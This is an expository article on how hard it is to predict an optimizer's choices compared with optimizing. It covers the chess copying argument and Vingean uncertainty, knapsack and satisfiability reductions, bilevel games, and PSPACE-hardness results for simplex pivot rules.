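# How hard it is to predict an optimizer's choices compared with optimizing oneself

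## What it means to predict an optimizer, and the argument from copying

An optimizer is an agent or algorithm that tries to pick the best option by a stated measure, such as a program that looks for the shortest tour through a list of cities or a chess player who looks for the strongest move. A predictor is any procedure that outputs another agent's choice, or probabilities for it, before anyone observes the choice. Computer scientists, economists, psychologists and philosophers have all had reasons to ask how hard predicting an optimizer is compared with optimizing. People who build AI systems more capable than themselves have a practical reason to ask, because they would like to know what those systems will do. A short, sound argument from chess suggests that predicting an optimizer must be at least as hard as optimizing, though the argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

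### The copying argument

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 (lecture slides, *Chess and Informatics*). If a novice could predict the exact move Deep Blue would make on each turn, the novice could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, applies this argument to Deep Blue's programmers and concludes that, in making a superhuman player, they necessarily gave up the ability to foresee its moves by intuition.

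Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story.

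Suppose a predictor can name the expert's choice in every situation the expert might face, using an amount T of resources per situation. Anyone with the predictor can then make the same choices and get the expert's results with the same resources. So if matching the expert's results takes more than T per situation, predicting the expert's choices does too. This argument depends on three premises.

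Copying an optimizer requires predicting its exact move. A forecaster who gives 5 percent to each of twenty legal moves may be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't identify which move to play. Even a predictor that names the right move 95 percent of the time will miss twice, on average, in a forty-move game, and in chess one bad move can lose the game.

A prediction also has to arrive in time. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry correctly points out that a person could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by working through its computations on paper, given an unfeasible number of hours. The same is true of any deterministic program whose code is available. In Arbital's wording, the programmers cannot predict the moves "without machine aid", but the principle needs a time limit too.

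Finally, the prediction has to cover any position that the predictor might face, including positions the optimizer never reached. Someone who has memorized the six games of the 1997 match can recite Deep Blue's moves in them, but this helps them copy Deep Blue only until a new opponent departs from those games.

Even with all three premises, the argument shows only that whoever can predict the expert can match its play. A player who matches the expert may still be unable to predict it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a game so small that a person who knows the basic strategies can hold any opponent to a draw, however intelligent. Yet all nine opening moves lead to a draw if both sides play well, so one perfect player cannot predict another's first move without knowing how the other chooses among them.

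Mistakes also make an optimizer harder to predict. A bounded agent chooses with limited search, rules of thumb or noise, so it often misses the best option. Nearly every real optimizer of interest is bounded. *Road to Perfection* (2021), a study of chess and Go programs in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, infers from the varied outcomes of their self-play games that even the best programs still err, since perfect players would reach the same result every time. An exact predictor of such a program has to reproduce its errors, so even full knowledge of perfect chess, which nobody has, would not be enough. Unpredictability is therefore poor evidence of skill. Arbital notes that a program might surprise people because it searches where they find searching difficult, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

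The argument implies that a predictor needs at least as much computing power as the most efficient way of playing as well as the expert, which may be far less than the expert uses. For example, modern programs play much better chess than Deep Blue with much less computing power, according to Arbital's *Deep Blue*.

The argument also doesn't establish how a predictor works inside. A table listing Deep Blue's move in every position would predict it perfectly without containing anything like a plan. A comment on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) describes a similar case, in which Kasparov sees every possible position beforehand and gives a probability for each of his own moves, and a machine then plays from the record. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to build such a table, but researchers have trained networks on engine moves and produced ones that pick strong moves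 without searching.

### Knowing the result without knowing the move

A weak chess player facing Deep Blue can be very confident that the computer will win without being able to predict its moves. Arbital calls this "Vingean uncertainty". As an agent gets more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it means for a poor chess player to believe that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The poor player predicts each man's move by looking for the best move he can find, so in any given position he predicts the same move for both. His belief affects only the odds he gives on the result. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He confidently predicts that they will arrive, even though he cannot predict a single turn.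 To make that prediction, he needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

Several readers found this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One compared it to a thermostat set to 20°C. The room's temperature is predictable indefinitely, but the times when the heating switches on depend on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The comparison seems right, and it makes the observation less mysterious. When an agent keeps correcting its course toward a known target and is strong enough to reach it, the result is easier to predict than the steps. The agent's strength matters because knowing that Kasparov wants to win is little help in predicting the winner when his opponent is equally good.

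Arbital uses a hypothetical player, RandomBlue, to argue that assigning probabilities to moves does not replace this knowledge of aims. At each turn, a spectator assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue draws its move at random from those probabilities. The spectator therefore assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves at every turn, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

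The difference is in what the spectator can infer from a surprising move. Let EU[x] be Deep Blue's estimate of its winning chances after move x. If the spectator expected x and Deep Blue plays z, then its search found EU[z] > EU[x], and z is probably stronger than any move the spectator had seen. An unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move picked by chance. The spectator's beliefs about the game therefore include information that the move probabilities leave out. This is possible only because the spectator lacks the computing power to trace where each move leads.

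A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* objected that a forecaster who is certain Kasparov would never make a particular dreadful move should give it zero probability, and then the randomized player will never make it either. That is true, but a forecaster who cannot tell dreadful moves from brilliant ones does not know which moves should get zero. If the forecaster gives blunders a total probability of 1 percent at each turn, the randomized player has about a one-in-three chance of blundering at least once in forty moves. Another reader observed that an opponent who picks legal moves at random is also unpredictable, but each surprise from that opponent makes one more confident of winning. Confidence in the result has to come from knowing the agent's goal and how good it is at achieving it.

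### What a claim about prediction has to specify

Calling an agent "hard to predict" leaves at least three things open, the most obvious being what the predictor has to output. It may have to give the choice itself, such as the next move or the exact tour. It may instead have to give only the choice's value, such as the length of the shortest tour, or the result, or a probability for each option. Only a prediction of the choice itself lets the predictor copy it, and the other predictions can take much less computation.

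The difficulty of prediction also depends on what the predictor knows. A predictor that sees only the problem has to solve it or guess how the agent would. One that has the agent's program can run it, so prediction needs no more computation than running the program does, and it is an open question whether some shortcut needs less. (An agent that can consult the predictor and do the opposite raises a different difficulty.) A predictor that has only the agent's past choices must extrapolate from them, and they may fit many different agents.

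The amount of computation that prediction takes also depends on whether we count preparation. Looking up a move in the imaginary table of Deep Blue's moves takes an instant, but filling the table takes one full search per position. Suppose that preparation takes C units of computation, each prediction takes c, and each of the agent's own decisions takes a larger amount a. Prediction then uses less computation overall only after more than C/(a − c) predictions. A trained predictor can therefore use less computation than the agent if we leave out the training, but more if we include it.

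### Reductions, P, NP and PSPACE

When an agent is an algorithm with a precise problem to solve, computer scientists can often use reductions to prove how hard the agent is to predict. A reduction is a method for solving one problem using a solver for another. For example, finding the median of a list reduces to sorting it, because you can sort the list and read off the middle entry. Sorting is therefore at least as hard as finding the median, apart from the extra work the reduction adds. The copying argument reduces playing well to predicting a good player, and this reduction adds almost no work.

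Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how the computing resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input, n. Growth is "polynomial" if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Example: does this list contain the same number twice?
- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Example: does this social network contain a group of k people who are all friends with each other?
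- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Example: in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, can the player to move force a win? A program can try the lines of play one at a time and reuse the same memory.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking one group takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. This problem, the traveling-salesman problem and tens of thousands of others reduce to each other, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and PSPACE-hard if every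 problem in PSPACE does. These definitions concern growth with the input size n, so they do not apply to chess on its ordinary board, which is a single finite problem.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, but nobody has proved that either larger class contains a problem outside P. NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness results are therefore conditional. An NP-hard prediction problem has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP, and a PSPACE-hard one has none unless P = PSPACE.

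P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote him as feeling, for the first time, that a proof "is not far". Days before his remark, Anthropic and OpenAI had released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had regarded this problem as a "warmup" since the late 1970s. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that P ≠ NP remains a large step up because the new result concerns computations built from additions and multiplications, which could be much weaker than computation in general. Both men expect that P ≠ NP, and the hardness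 results depend on it.

Stronger assumptions have proved less safe. According to the exponential-time hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a formula made of three-variable clauses. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow listed a strong version of the hypothesis among the assumptions nobody could be completely sure of, though he thought a disproof unlikely in the near future. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted both versions with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Its running time is still far from polynomial, so it does not disprove P ≠ NP.

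The same episode shows why the overhead of a reduction matters. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm doesn't help with the traveling-salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much. If n cities became n² variables, solving the 3-SAT version could be slower than solving the original problem directly, even if the new algorithm greatly lowered the exponent.

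NP-hardness is worst-case hardness. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up in practice. Satisfiability is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), yet even if P ≠ NP, solvers could work well on the formulas people care about, as Computational Complexity notes. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm it discusses will ever beat the solvers already in practical use. Average-case hardness is a stronger property: the problem is difficult on typical inputs from a stated distribution. Cryptographers need it, because a cipher with only a few hard-to-find keys would protect almost nobody. A proof that predicting some agent is NP-hard therefore does not rule out a fast predictor that is right in nearly every situation the agent faces.

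## Predicting a perfect packer one item at a time

In the knapsack problem, a packer has a bag that holds a total weight of W and a list of n items. Item i has weight w_i and value v_i, all positive whole numbers. The packer wants a set of items that weighs at most W and has the highest total value possible, and a perfect packer always finds one.

An observer who could predict every item a perfect packer will choose could pack just as well by copying the prediction. Suppose instead that the observer has a predictor that takes any list of items, any capacity and one item from the list, and outputs only whether the best packing includes that item. For a list of n items, n of these predictions are enough to produce the best packing.

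### From one item to the whole packing

Assume for now that each instance has only one best packing. The observer proceeds as follows.

1. Ask whether the best packing includes item 1.
2. If it does, put item 1 in the bag and subtract w_1 from the capacity. If it doesn't, throw item 1 away.
3. The remaining items and the remaining capacity make up a smaller knapsack problem. Ask about item 2 in that problem, and carry on to item n.

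This works because the rest of the larger problem's best packing is always the best packing of the smaller problem. If the best packing includes item 1, its other items must make the best use of the remaining capacity, since otherwise a better selection could replace them and improve the whole.

Take a bag of capacity 10 and these four items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
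| A | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 22 | 4.4 |
| C | 5 | 21 | 4.2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The best packing is B and C, which fill the bag exactly and are worth 43. Four questions to the predictor, one per item, are enough to find it. The predictor answers no for A, which removes A from the list. It answers yes for B while C and D are still on the list, which leaves a capacity of 5. It then answers yes for C, which fills the bag, and no for D.

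Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction, because it finds a solution using only yes-or-no answers. It also limits how much faster prediction can be than packing. If the predictor needs at most time T on problems of up to n items, the observer can pack perfectly in time nT plus a little bookkeeping. For a hundred items, a predictor can therefore be at most about a hundred times faster in the worst case than the fastest perfect packing algorithm. Conversely, anyone who can pack perfectly can predict an item by packing the bag and looking inside.

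Perfect packing is NP-hard. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Recitation 19* gives a short proof from the Partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes an item whose weight and value both equal that number, and the capacity is half the total. The best packing fills the bag exactly if and only if the numbers split evenly. A polynomial-time predictor of single items would therefore solve Partition, and P would equal NP.

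Now consider a packer who sorts the items by value per unit of weight and takes each one that still fits. This packer takes A, finds no room for B or C, and adds D, ending with a packing worth 31. To predict it, an observer sorts the list and goes down it, which takes a computer about a second for a million items. The bag, the items and the question about each item are the same as before. Only the demand that the packing be the best one has gone, so the hardness must come from that demand. The copying argument applies to the sorting packer too, but all it gives the copier is a packing worth 31, which was never hard to get. (How people pack is an empirical matter, and they are not as regular as either packer.)

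### When several packings are best

Many instances have more than one best packing. With twenty identical items and room for ten, there are 184,756. Suppose there are two identical items and room for one, and the predictor answers yes whenever some best packing includes the item. It answers yes for both, so an observer who asked about each item in the original problem would overfill the bag. The observer can prevent this by shrinking the problem after each answer, because the second item no longer fits once the first is in the bag.

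The observer then always ends up with a best packing, but it may not be the one the packer chose. Exact prediction requires the packer to break ties by a fixed rule. One suitable rule finds the earliest item on the list that is in one of two best packings but not the other, and chooses the packing that includes it. If the packer always follows this rule, its choice in each smaller problem matches the rest of its choice in the larger one, so the answers together give the packing it chose.

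The values themselves can carry the rule. Multiply every value by 2ⁿ and add a bonus of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ to item i. All the bonuses together come to 2ⁿ − 1, which is less than the smallest difference between two packings that were not tied, so the bonuses never make a worse packing win. Among packings that were tied, no two have the same total bonus, and the highest bonus belongs to the packing that the rule selects. The numbers grow by only about n binary digits. (An actual algorithm's ties may depend on its internal workings, which is a separate difficulty.)

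### The same method for satisfying assignments

A similar search finds true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025) assumes a procedure that determines only whether a formula is satisfiable. The search sets the first variable to false and uses this procedure to check whether the rest of the formula can still come out true. If it can, the search keeps that value. Otherwise, it sets the variable to true. It then repeats the step for each remaining variable. *Lecture Notes 4* (Bun, 2023) counts n + 1 checks for n variables, including an initial check of whether the formula is satisfiable.

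For example, the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃)" is satisfiable with x₁ false, so x₁ stays false. Making x₂ false too would violate the first clause, so x₂ must be true. The second clause then requires x₃ to be true.

The yes-or-no question has to be about parts of the solution, because knowing only whether a solution exists may not be enough to find one. In Hadzilacos's example of factoring, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a number has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find them. In Bun's general version of the reduction, the question is whether some solution begins with a given string of digits. Answering this for longer and longer strings would give the factors one digit at a time.

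The procedure tries false first, so it finds the satisfying assignment that comes first in dictionary order, with false before true. It therefore also predicts an optimizer that ranks satisfying assignments in that order.

### How hard one choice of an optimizer is to predict

Predicting a single choice of an optimizer seems to be harder than any problem in NP. Showing someone B and C is enough to prove that a packing worth at least 43 exists, but proving that the best packing includes B also requires ruling out every better packing without B, and there may be no short way to do that. The textbook chapter *The Polynomial Hierarchy* makes the same point about the traveling salesman problem, for which nobody knows a short proof that a given length is the shortest possible.

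Complexity theorists describe such problems with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question in NP in one step. The class "P with an NP oracle" contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using this oracle. For the knapsack problem, such an algorithm first finds the best value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values ("is there a packing worth at least 40?"). It then decides which items to pack, one at a time.

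In 1988 Krentel defined OptP, the class of functions computed by taking the largest or smallest value over a set of feasible solutions. Jenner and Torán describe his main results in *The Complexity of Obtaining Solutions for Problems in NP and NL*. The knapsack problem is complete for OptP, meaning that it belongs to the class and every function in the class reduces to it. Krentel also proved that every function computable in polynomial time with an NP oracle reduces to a function in OptP. An observer who could predict the perfect packer could therefore compute any such function without the oracle.

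The proof turns the run of an algorithm with an oracle into an optimization problem. A candidate solution is a list of guessed oracle answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and every 1 must come with a proof that the answer is yes. Yes answers to NP questions have short proofs. The best candidate is the one that forms the largest binary number. Since every yes is proved, the only possible errors are false noes. Correcting the earliest false no changes a 0 into a 1 and makes the number larger, whatever comes after it. The largest candidate therefore has every answer right, and the algorithm's output follows from it.

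Ties between best packings are hard to detect. *Uniqueness in quadratic and hyperbolic 0-1 programming problems* (2013) cites Papadimitriou's proof that deciding whether a knapsack problem has only one best packing is complete for P with an NP oracle. An observer therefore has no efficient way to check for ties before deciding whether a tie-breaking rule is needed.

In 1998 Reith and Vollmer, in *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae*, determined how hard it is to predict one variable of an optimal solution. They asked whether the last variable is true in the satisfying assignment that comes first in dictionary order. The answer depends on which kinds of clause the formula may contain. For every set of allowed clauses, the question is either in P or complete for P with an NP oracle, with nothing in between. It is in P in these cases:

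- setting every variable to false always satisfies the formula;
- every clause amounts to conditions on at most two variables each;
- every clause amounts to "or" conditions with at most one un-negated variable each, or with at most one negated variable each;
- every clause amounts to equations that say whether the number of true variables among those listed is odd or even.

Finding the first variable's value takes one question to the oracle, which is whether the formula can be true if that variable is false. But the last variable's value can depend on all the earlier ones, which the procedure settles one at a time.

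One of Reith and Vollmer's examples shows even more clearly than the two packers that finding the best solution can be hard when finding some solution is easy. Each clause in the formula names three variables and is satisfied when only the first is true, only the second is true, or all three are true. Setting every variable to true satisfies any such formula, so finding a satisfying assignment takes no computation. But finding the first satisfying assignment in dictionary order is complete for the minimizing half of OptP, and predicting just the last variable of that assignment is complete for P with an NP oracle.

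### Why the value doesn't give away the items

A predictor that gives the exact value of the best packing is as useful as one that answers questions about items. The equation that *Finding Probably Approximate Optimal Solutions by Training to Estimate the Optimal Values* (2025) uses for the knapsack problem shows why. Let V(S, W) be the best value obtainable from a set of items S with capacity W. For an item k that fits in the bag, and with R as the set of all the other items,

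V(R and k, W) = max { v_k + V(R, W − w_k), V(R, W) }.

The first term is the best value with item k and the second is the best value without it, so comparing these two exact values settles whether the packer takes k. For item A in the example, the first is 30 + 1 = 31 and the second is 43, so the packer leaves A out.

In some other problems, finding the exact value seems easier than finding a full solution. The largest group of mutual friends in a network of 1,000 people has between 1 and 1,000 members, so about ten yes-or-no questions to an NP oracle are enough to find its size. The length of the shortest tour through a list of cities can have as many digits as the distances in the input, and finding it is as hard as anything a polynomial-time algorithm can compute with an NP oracle. Krentel proved that if a logarithmic number of questions were always enough for such computations, P would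 equal NP. Even so, someone with a predictor of group sizes could also find the members, by removing people one at a time and putting a person back whenever the size of the largest group fell.

Approximating the value of the best packing takes much less computation than finding it exactly. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) cites an algorithm, published by Ibarra and Kim in 1975, that always finds a packing worth at least 99 percent of the best in polynomial time. But this is little help in predicting which items the best packing contains. Suppose the capacity is 10, item X has weight 10 and value 100, and items Y and Z each have weight 5, with values 50 and 49. The best packing is X alone. Packing Y and Z instead achieves 99 percent of the best value but gets all three items wrong. An estimate that may be off by one percent cannot settle whether X belongs in the bag, because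 the best values with and without X differ by only one percent.

Some researchers have therefore measured closeness by comparing the parts of solutions. *Approximating solution structure of the Weighted Sentence Alignment problem* (2014) traces this idea, called "structure approximation", to work by Hamilton, Müller, van Rooij and Wareham with applications in cognitive psychology. The results are mostly negative. In *Hamming Approximation of NP Witnesses* (2012), Sheldon and Young consider solutions written as strings of n zeros and ones. They prove for various well-known NP-complete problems that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a string that agrees with some solution in n/2 + n^ε places, for any fixed ε above zero. This is again a worst-case result, and for large n it rules out guaranteeing even 60 percent agreement.

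*SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between value and content in practice. The researchers built nine graphs in which the task is to find the largest set of points with no two joined by an edge. Each graph encodes between 240 and 999 equations, with as many true-or-false variables, and every equation fixes whether an odd or even number of its three variables are true. By design, each graph has a single best set, which the researchers know in advance. They ran thirteen configurations of existing solvers in 154 eight-hour runs, and no run found the best set. On the seven largest graphs, the best solvers came within 1.5 percent of the best set's size on average. But where the solvers' sets gave variables consistent values, about half of those values were wrong, about as many as random guessing would get wrong.

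This can happen because, among assignments that violate exactly two of the equations, even the closest to the true solution differs from it in 86 to 404 variables, depending on the graph.

### Which instances are easy

These nine graphs are also easy for an algorithm that recognizes what they encode. Verma and colleagues wrote a program that recovers the equations from the graph and solves them by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. It found the best set in under 0.08 seconds on every graph. Odd-or-even equations are one of Reith and Vollmer's easy cases. That general-purpose solvers failed for eight hours is therefore no evidence that the optimizer's choice was hard to predict for someone who knew how the problem had arisen.

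Knapsack problems are easy when the capacity is a small whole number. The equation for V lets a program fill in a table with one row per item and one column per capacity from 0 to W, then read the best packing off the table. The example with four items needs 44 entries. A suitcase with a limit of 23 kilograms and fifty items weighed to the gram needs about 1.15 million, which a computer fills in well under a second. The method fails when W has many digits, because each extra digit makes the table about ten times larger. A capacity of thirty digits would need more columns than any computer could store. Some problems are easy even then. For example, if all the items weigh the same, the best packing consists of the most valuable ones that fit.

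### Acting before an optimizer

A planner, called the leader, sometimes has to act first, knowing that an optimizer, called the follower, will respond. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) studies a knapsack version in which an attacker forbids up to a fixed number of items and a defender then packs the most valuable bag possible from the rest. The problem is to decide whether the attacker can keep the bag's total value below a given target.

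With the four items from before, an attacker who may forbid one item should forbid B or C, which cuts the defender's total from 43 to 31. Forbidding A, the most valuable item, achieves nothing, because the defender wasn't going to take it. If the attacker may forbid two items, the best choice is A and B, which leaves the defender with C and D, worth 22. Since the best pair includes an item that is useless to forbid alone, the attacker cannot build up the best attack one item at a time.

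The attacker's problem is to decide whether some attack keeps the total below the target no matter which packing the defender then chooses. Questions of the form "is there a move such that for every reply ..." make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, provided that a polynomial-time algorithm can check the outcome given the move and the reply. Equivalently, these are the problems in which a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can check a proposed move. In the knapsack game, the oracle predicts how well the defender can do.

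*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) proves that such problems are usually as hard as anything at this level. Many standard reductions between NP-complete problems match each element of a solution to one problem with an element of a solution to the other. Forbidding an element in one problem then has the same effect as forbidding its counterpart in the other, so the reduction carries over to the game in which an attacker forbids elements. The method covers at least 26 classic problems, including the knapsack and traveling-salesman problems. The natural two-level version of each problem is complete for the second level, and the k-level version is complete for level k. When the number of turns can grow with the input, the games are PSPACE-complete.

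A planner can therefore face a harder problem than predicting the follower. An attacker who may forbid ten of a hundred items has about 17 trillion options, and even a perfect predictor of the defender that required no computation would evaluate only one option at a time. According to *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (2024), solving a problem that is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy might require solving exponentially many NP-complete problems, or a single NP-hard problem of exponential size. If P = NP, though, the hierarchy collapses into P.

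*On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2026) separates the difficulty of predicting the follower from the difficulty of the leader's own search, in problems where both players have linear objectives and constraints. If both make any number of yes-or-no choices, the leader's problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The paper proves that the same holds when the choices are whole numbers of any size, a question that had been open for over forty years. If the leader has only a fixed number of yes-or-no choices, the problem drops to P with an NP oracle. With five such choices, for example, the leader can go through all 32 combinations and predict the follower's response to each. If instead the follower has a fixed number of choices, prediction takes polynomial time and the leader's problem is NP-complete.

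The leader's problem can be hard even when the follower's choice is easy to predict. When both players set continuous quantities, the follower's problem is a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve, but the leader's problem is NP-complete even if the leader sets only one number.

These results assume that a follower with several equally good responses picks the one the leader likes best. A cautious leader would assume the follower picks the one the leader likes least. *On the Complexity of Bilevel Independent Set Problem* (Muluk, 2026) analyzes both assumptions, combined with different objectives for the two players, for the problem of choosing points in a graph with no two joined by an edge. Depending on the combination, the leader's problem can be in P, NP-complete or complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even a leader who knows exactly what the follower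 wants may not know which of several equally good responses to prepare for.

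## Predicting which solution the simplex method and local search will reach

Some optimizers are much harder to predict than their problems are to solve, although predicting a perfect packer takes about as much computation as packing perfectly. A computer can find an optimal solution to a linear program in polynomial time, but when there are several optimal solutions, predicting which one a standard algorithm will return can be PSPACE-complete.

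### From corner to corner

Solving a linear program means finding values of several quantities that maximize or minimize a linear objective under linear constraints. Suppose a workshop earns 10 on each chair and 20 on each table. A chair takes one hour and a table takes two, and the workshop has 8 hours and materials for at most 6 chairs and 3 tables. On a graph with chairs on one axis and tables on the other, the feasible plans form a polygon with five corners, and at least one corner is optimal.

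The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at a corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no neighboring corner is better. With hundreds of quantities, the polygon becomes a solid in hundreds of dimensions, and a corner can have many better neighbors. A pivot rule determines which one the method moves to. Under Dantzig's rule, the method increases the variable, among those currently zero, that improves the objective most per unit of increase.

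If the algorithm starts from a plan of making nothing, Dantzig's rule increases tables first, because a table earns 20 and a chair earns 10. It stops at 3 tables, then adds 2 chairs, which uses up the hours and brings the profit to 80. Bland's rule, which increases the first variable on the list that raises profit, makes 6 chairs and then 1 table, which also earns 80. Both plans are optimal, so finding an optimal plan isn't enough to predict which one the algorithm will reach.

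At each corner, the variables that can be nonzero form the "basis". Each step, or pivot, adds one variable to the basis and removes another.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published linear programs on which the simplex method with Dantzig's pivot rule takes exponentially many steps. Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 ellipsoid algorithm solves every linear program in polynomial time, so a long simplex run doesn't mean that the problem itself is hard.

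### Predicting Dantzig's rule

Fearnley and Savani (2014), in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, considered an observer who knows the linear program and the starting corner. They proved that two questions about a given variable are PSPACE-complete:

- Is the variable in the basis of the optimal solution that Dantzig's rule finds?
- Does the variable ever enter the basis during the run?

Both results hold however the algorithm breaks ties between equally attractive pivots.

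An observer can always answer these questions by running the algorithm. This takes only polynomial memory, since the observer can forget each corner after leaving it, but it may take exponential time. The theorems imply that no method can answer them in polynomial time for every linear program unless P = PSPACE.

The copying argument still holds here, since anyone who can predict the final corner has an optimal solution. But predicting that corner can be much harder than finding an optimal solution with Khachiyan's algorithm, which doesn't require knowing what Dantzig's rule would do. This gap is possible only because Dantzig's rule sometimes takes far more steps than the problem requires. If a pivot rule always finished in polynomial time, an observer could predict its result in polynomial time by running it.

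### How the construction works

Fearnley and Savani's proof uses a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that moves between states. In each state, the agent takes one of several actions. Each action gives a reward and leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A policy specifies one action for every state.

The policy iteration algorithm improves a policy step by step. For each unused action, it computes an "appeal", which is how much the agent would gain by taking that action once and then returning to the current policy. Switching to any action with positive appeal improves the policy. If the algorithm makes one switch at a time, always to the action with the highest appeal, its switches match the pivots of Dantzig's rule on a corresponding linear program. Fearnley and Savani therefore needed a decision process in which these switches carry out an arbitrary computation.

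The computation uses a Boolean circuit F that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings. It starts from a given string and applies F repeatedly, 2ⁿ times in all. Each application can represent one step of a computer with n bits of memory. Such a computer has only 2ⁿ possible configurations, so after 2ⁿ steps it has either halted or begun to repeat itself. Finding one bit of the final string is therefore PSPACE-complete.

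The decision process has these parts:

- **Bits.** A state with two actions stores a bit, according to which action the policy uses there.
- **OR gates.** A state with a high value stands for "true" and one with a low value for "false". A state that leads to the better of two inputs then computes "or".
- **NOT gates.** A particular switch has appeal 4 if the input is false and appeal 1 if it is true. More appealing switches are always available while the circuit is computing, so this one happens only if the input is false.
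- **Delays.** Some actions work only with probability p and otherwise leave the agent where it is. The agent can keep trying at no cost, so such an action is eventually worth as much as one that always works, but its appeal is only p times as large. A smaller p makes the algorithm switch to it later.
- **A clock.** This is a modified version of an earlier example on which Dantzig's rule takes exponentially many steps. It goes through 2ⁿ phases. Advancing it has an appeal between 0.25 and 0.5, so it waits until the circuit has finished its work.

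There are two copies of the circuit. In each phase, one copy computes F while the other stores the result as its next input. They swap roles when the clock advances. With n = 50, the algorithm goes through about 10¹⁵ phases, although the description of the decision process grows only polynomially with n and the size of the circuit.

This is enough to prove that it is hard to predict whether a variable ever enters the basis, since the corresponding switch happens only if a certain bit becomes 0. For the final solution to be hard to predict too, the bit must also keep its last value until the algorithm stops. Fearnley and Savani therefore added a switch with appeal 0.2, which happens only after the clock's last phase. After this switch, both actions at the state that stores the bit lead to the same large reward, so they are equally good and the algorithm never changes the bit again. There are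 optimal policies with either value of the bit, and the computation determines which one the algorithm returns.

### When only one solution is optimal

The result about the final solution depends on ties between optimal solutions, as Fearnley and Savani point out. If a linear program has only one optimal solution, an observer can find it with any polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming and know that Dantzig's rule will end there. A small change to the numbers can often remove the ties. In the workshop, one extra cent of profit per table makes 3 tables and 2 chairs the only optimal plan. But predicting whether a variable ever enters the basis remains hard even when the optimal solution is unique.

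A newer result distinguishes more clearly between predicting a method's answer and predicting its steps. Wolfe's method finds the point closest to the origin in the smallest convex shape that contains a given set of points. There is always exactly one closest point, and other algorithms can find it in polynomial time. The method keeps a small active set of the given points, adding and removing points as it runs. Disser and Mosis (2026), in *Wolfe's Minimum-Norm-Point Method Generalizes the Simplex Method*, translated linear programs into sets of points so that each possible simplex run corresponds to exactly one run of Wolfe's method. Deciding whether the method, with Wolfe's original rule, ever adds a particular point is therefore PSPACE-hard. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

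The same translation gives examples on which the Lawson–Hanson algorithm takes exponentially many steps. This algorithm, which is included in MATLAB and SciPy, fits data using only nonnegative coefficients. On a matrix with 62 columns, it can add variables to its active set more than a billion times.

### A flow network that solves Partition

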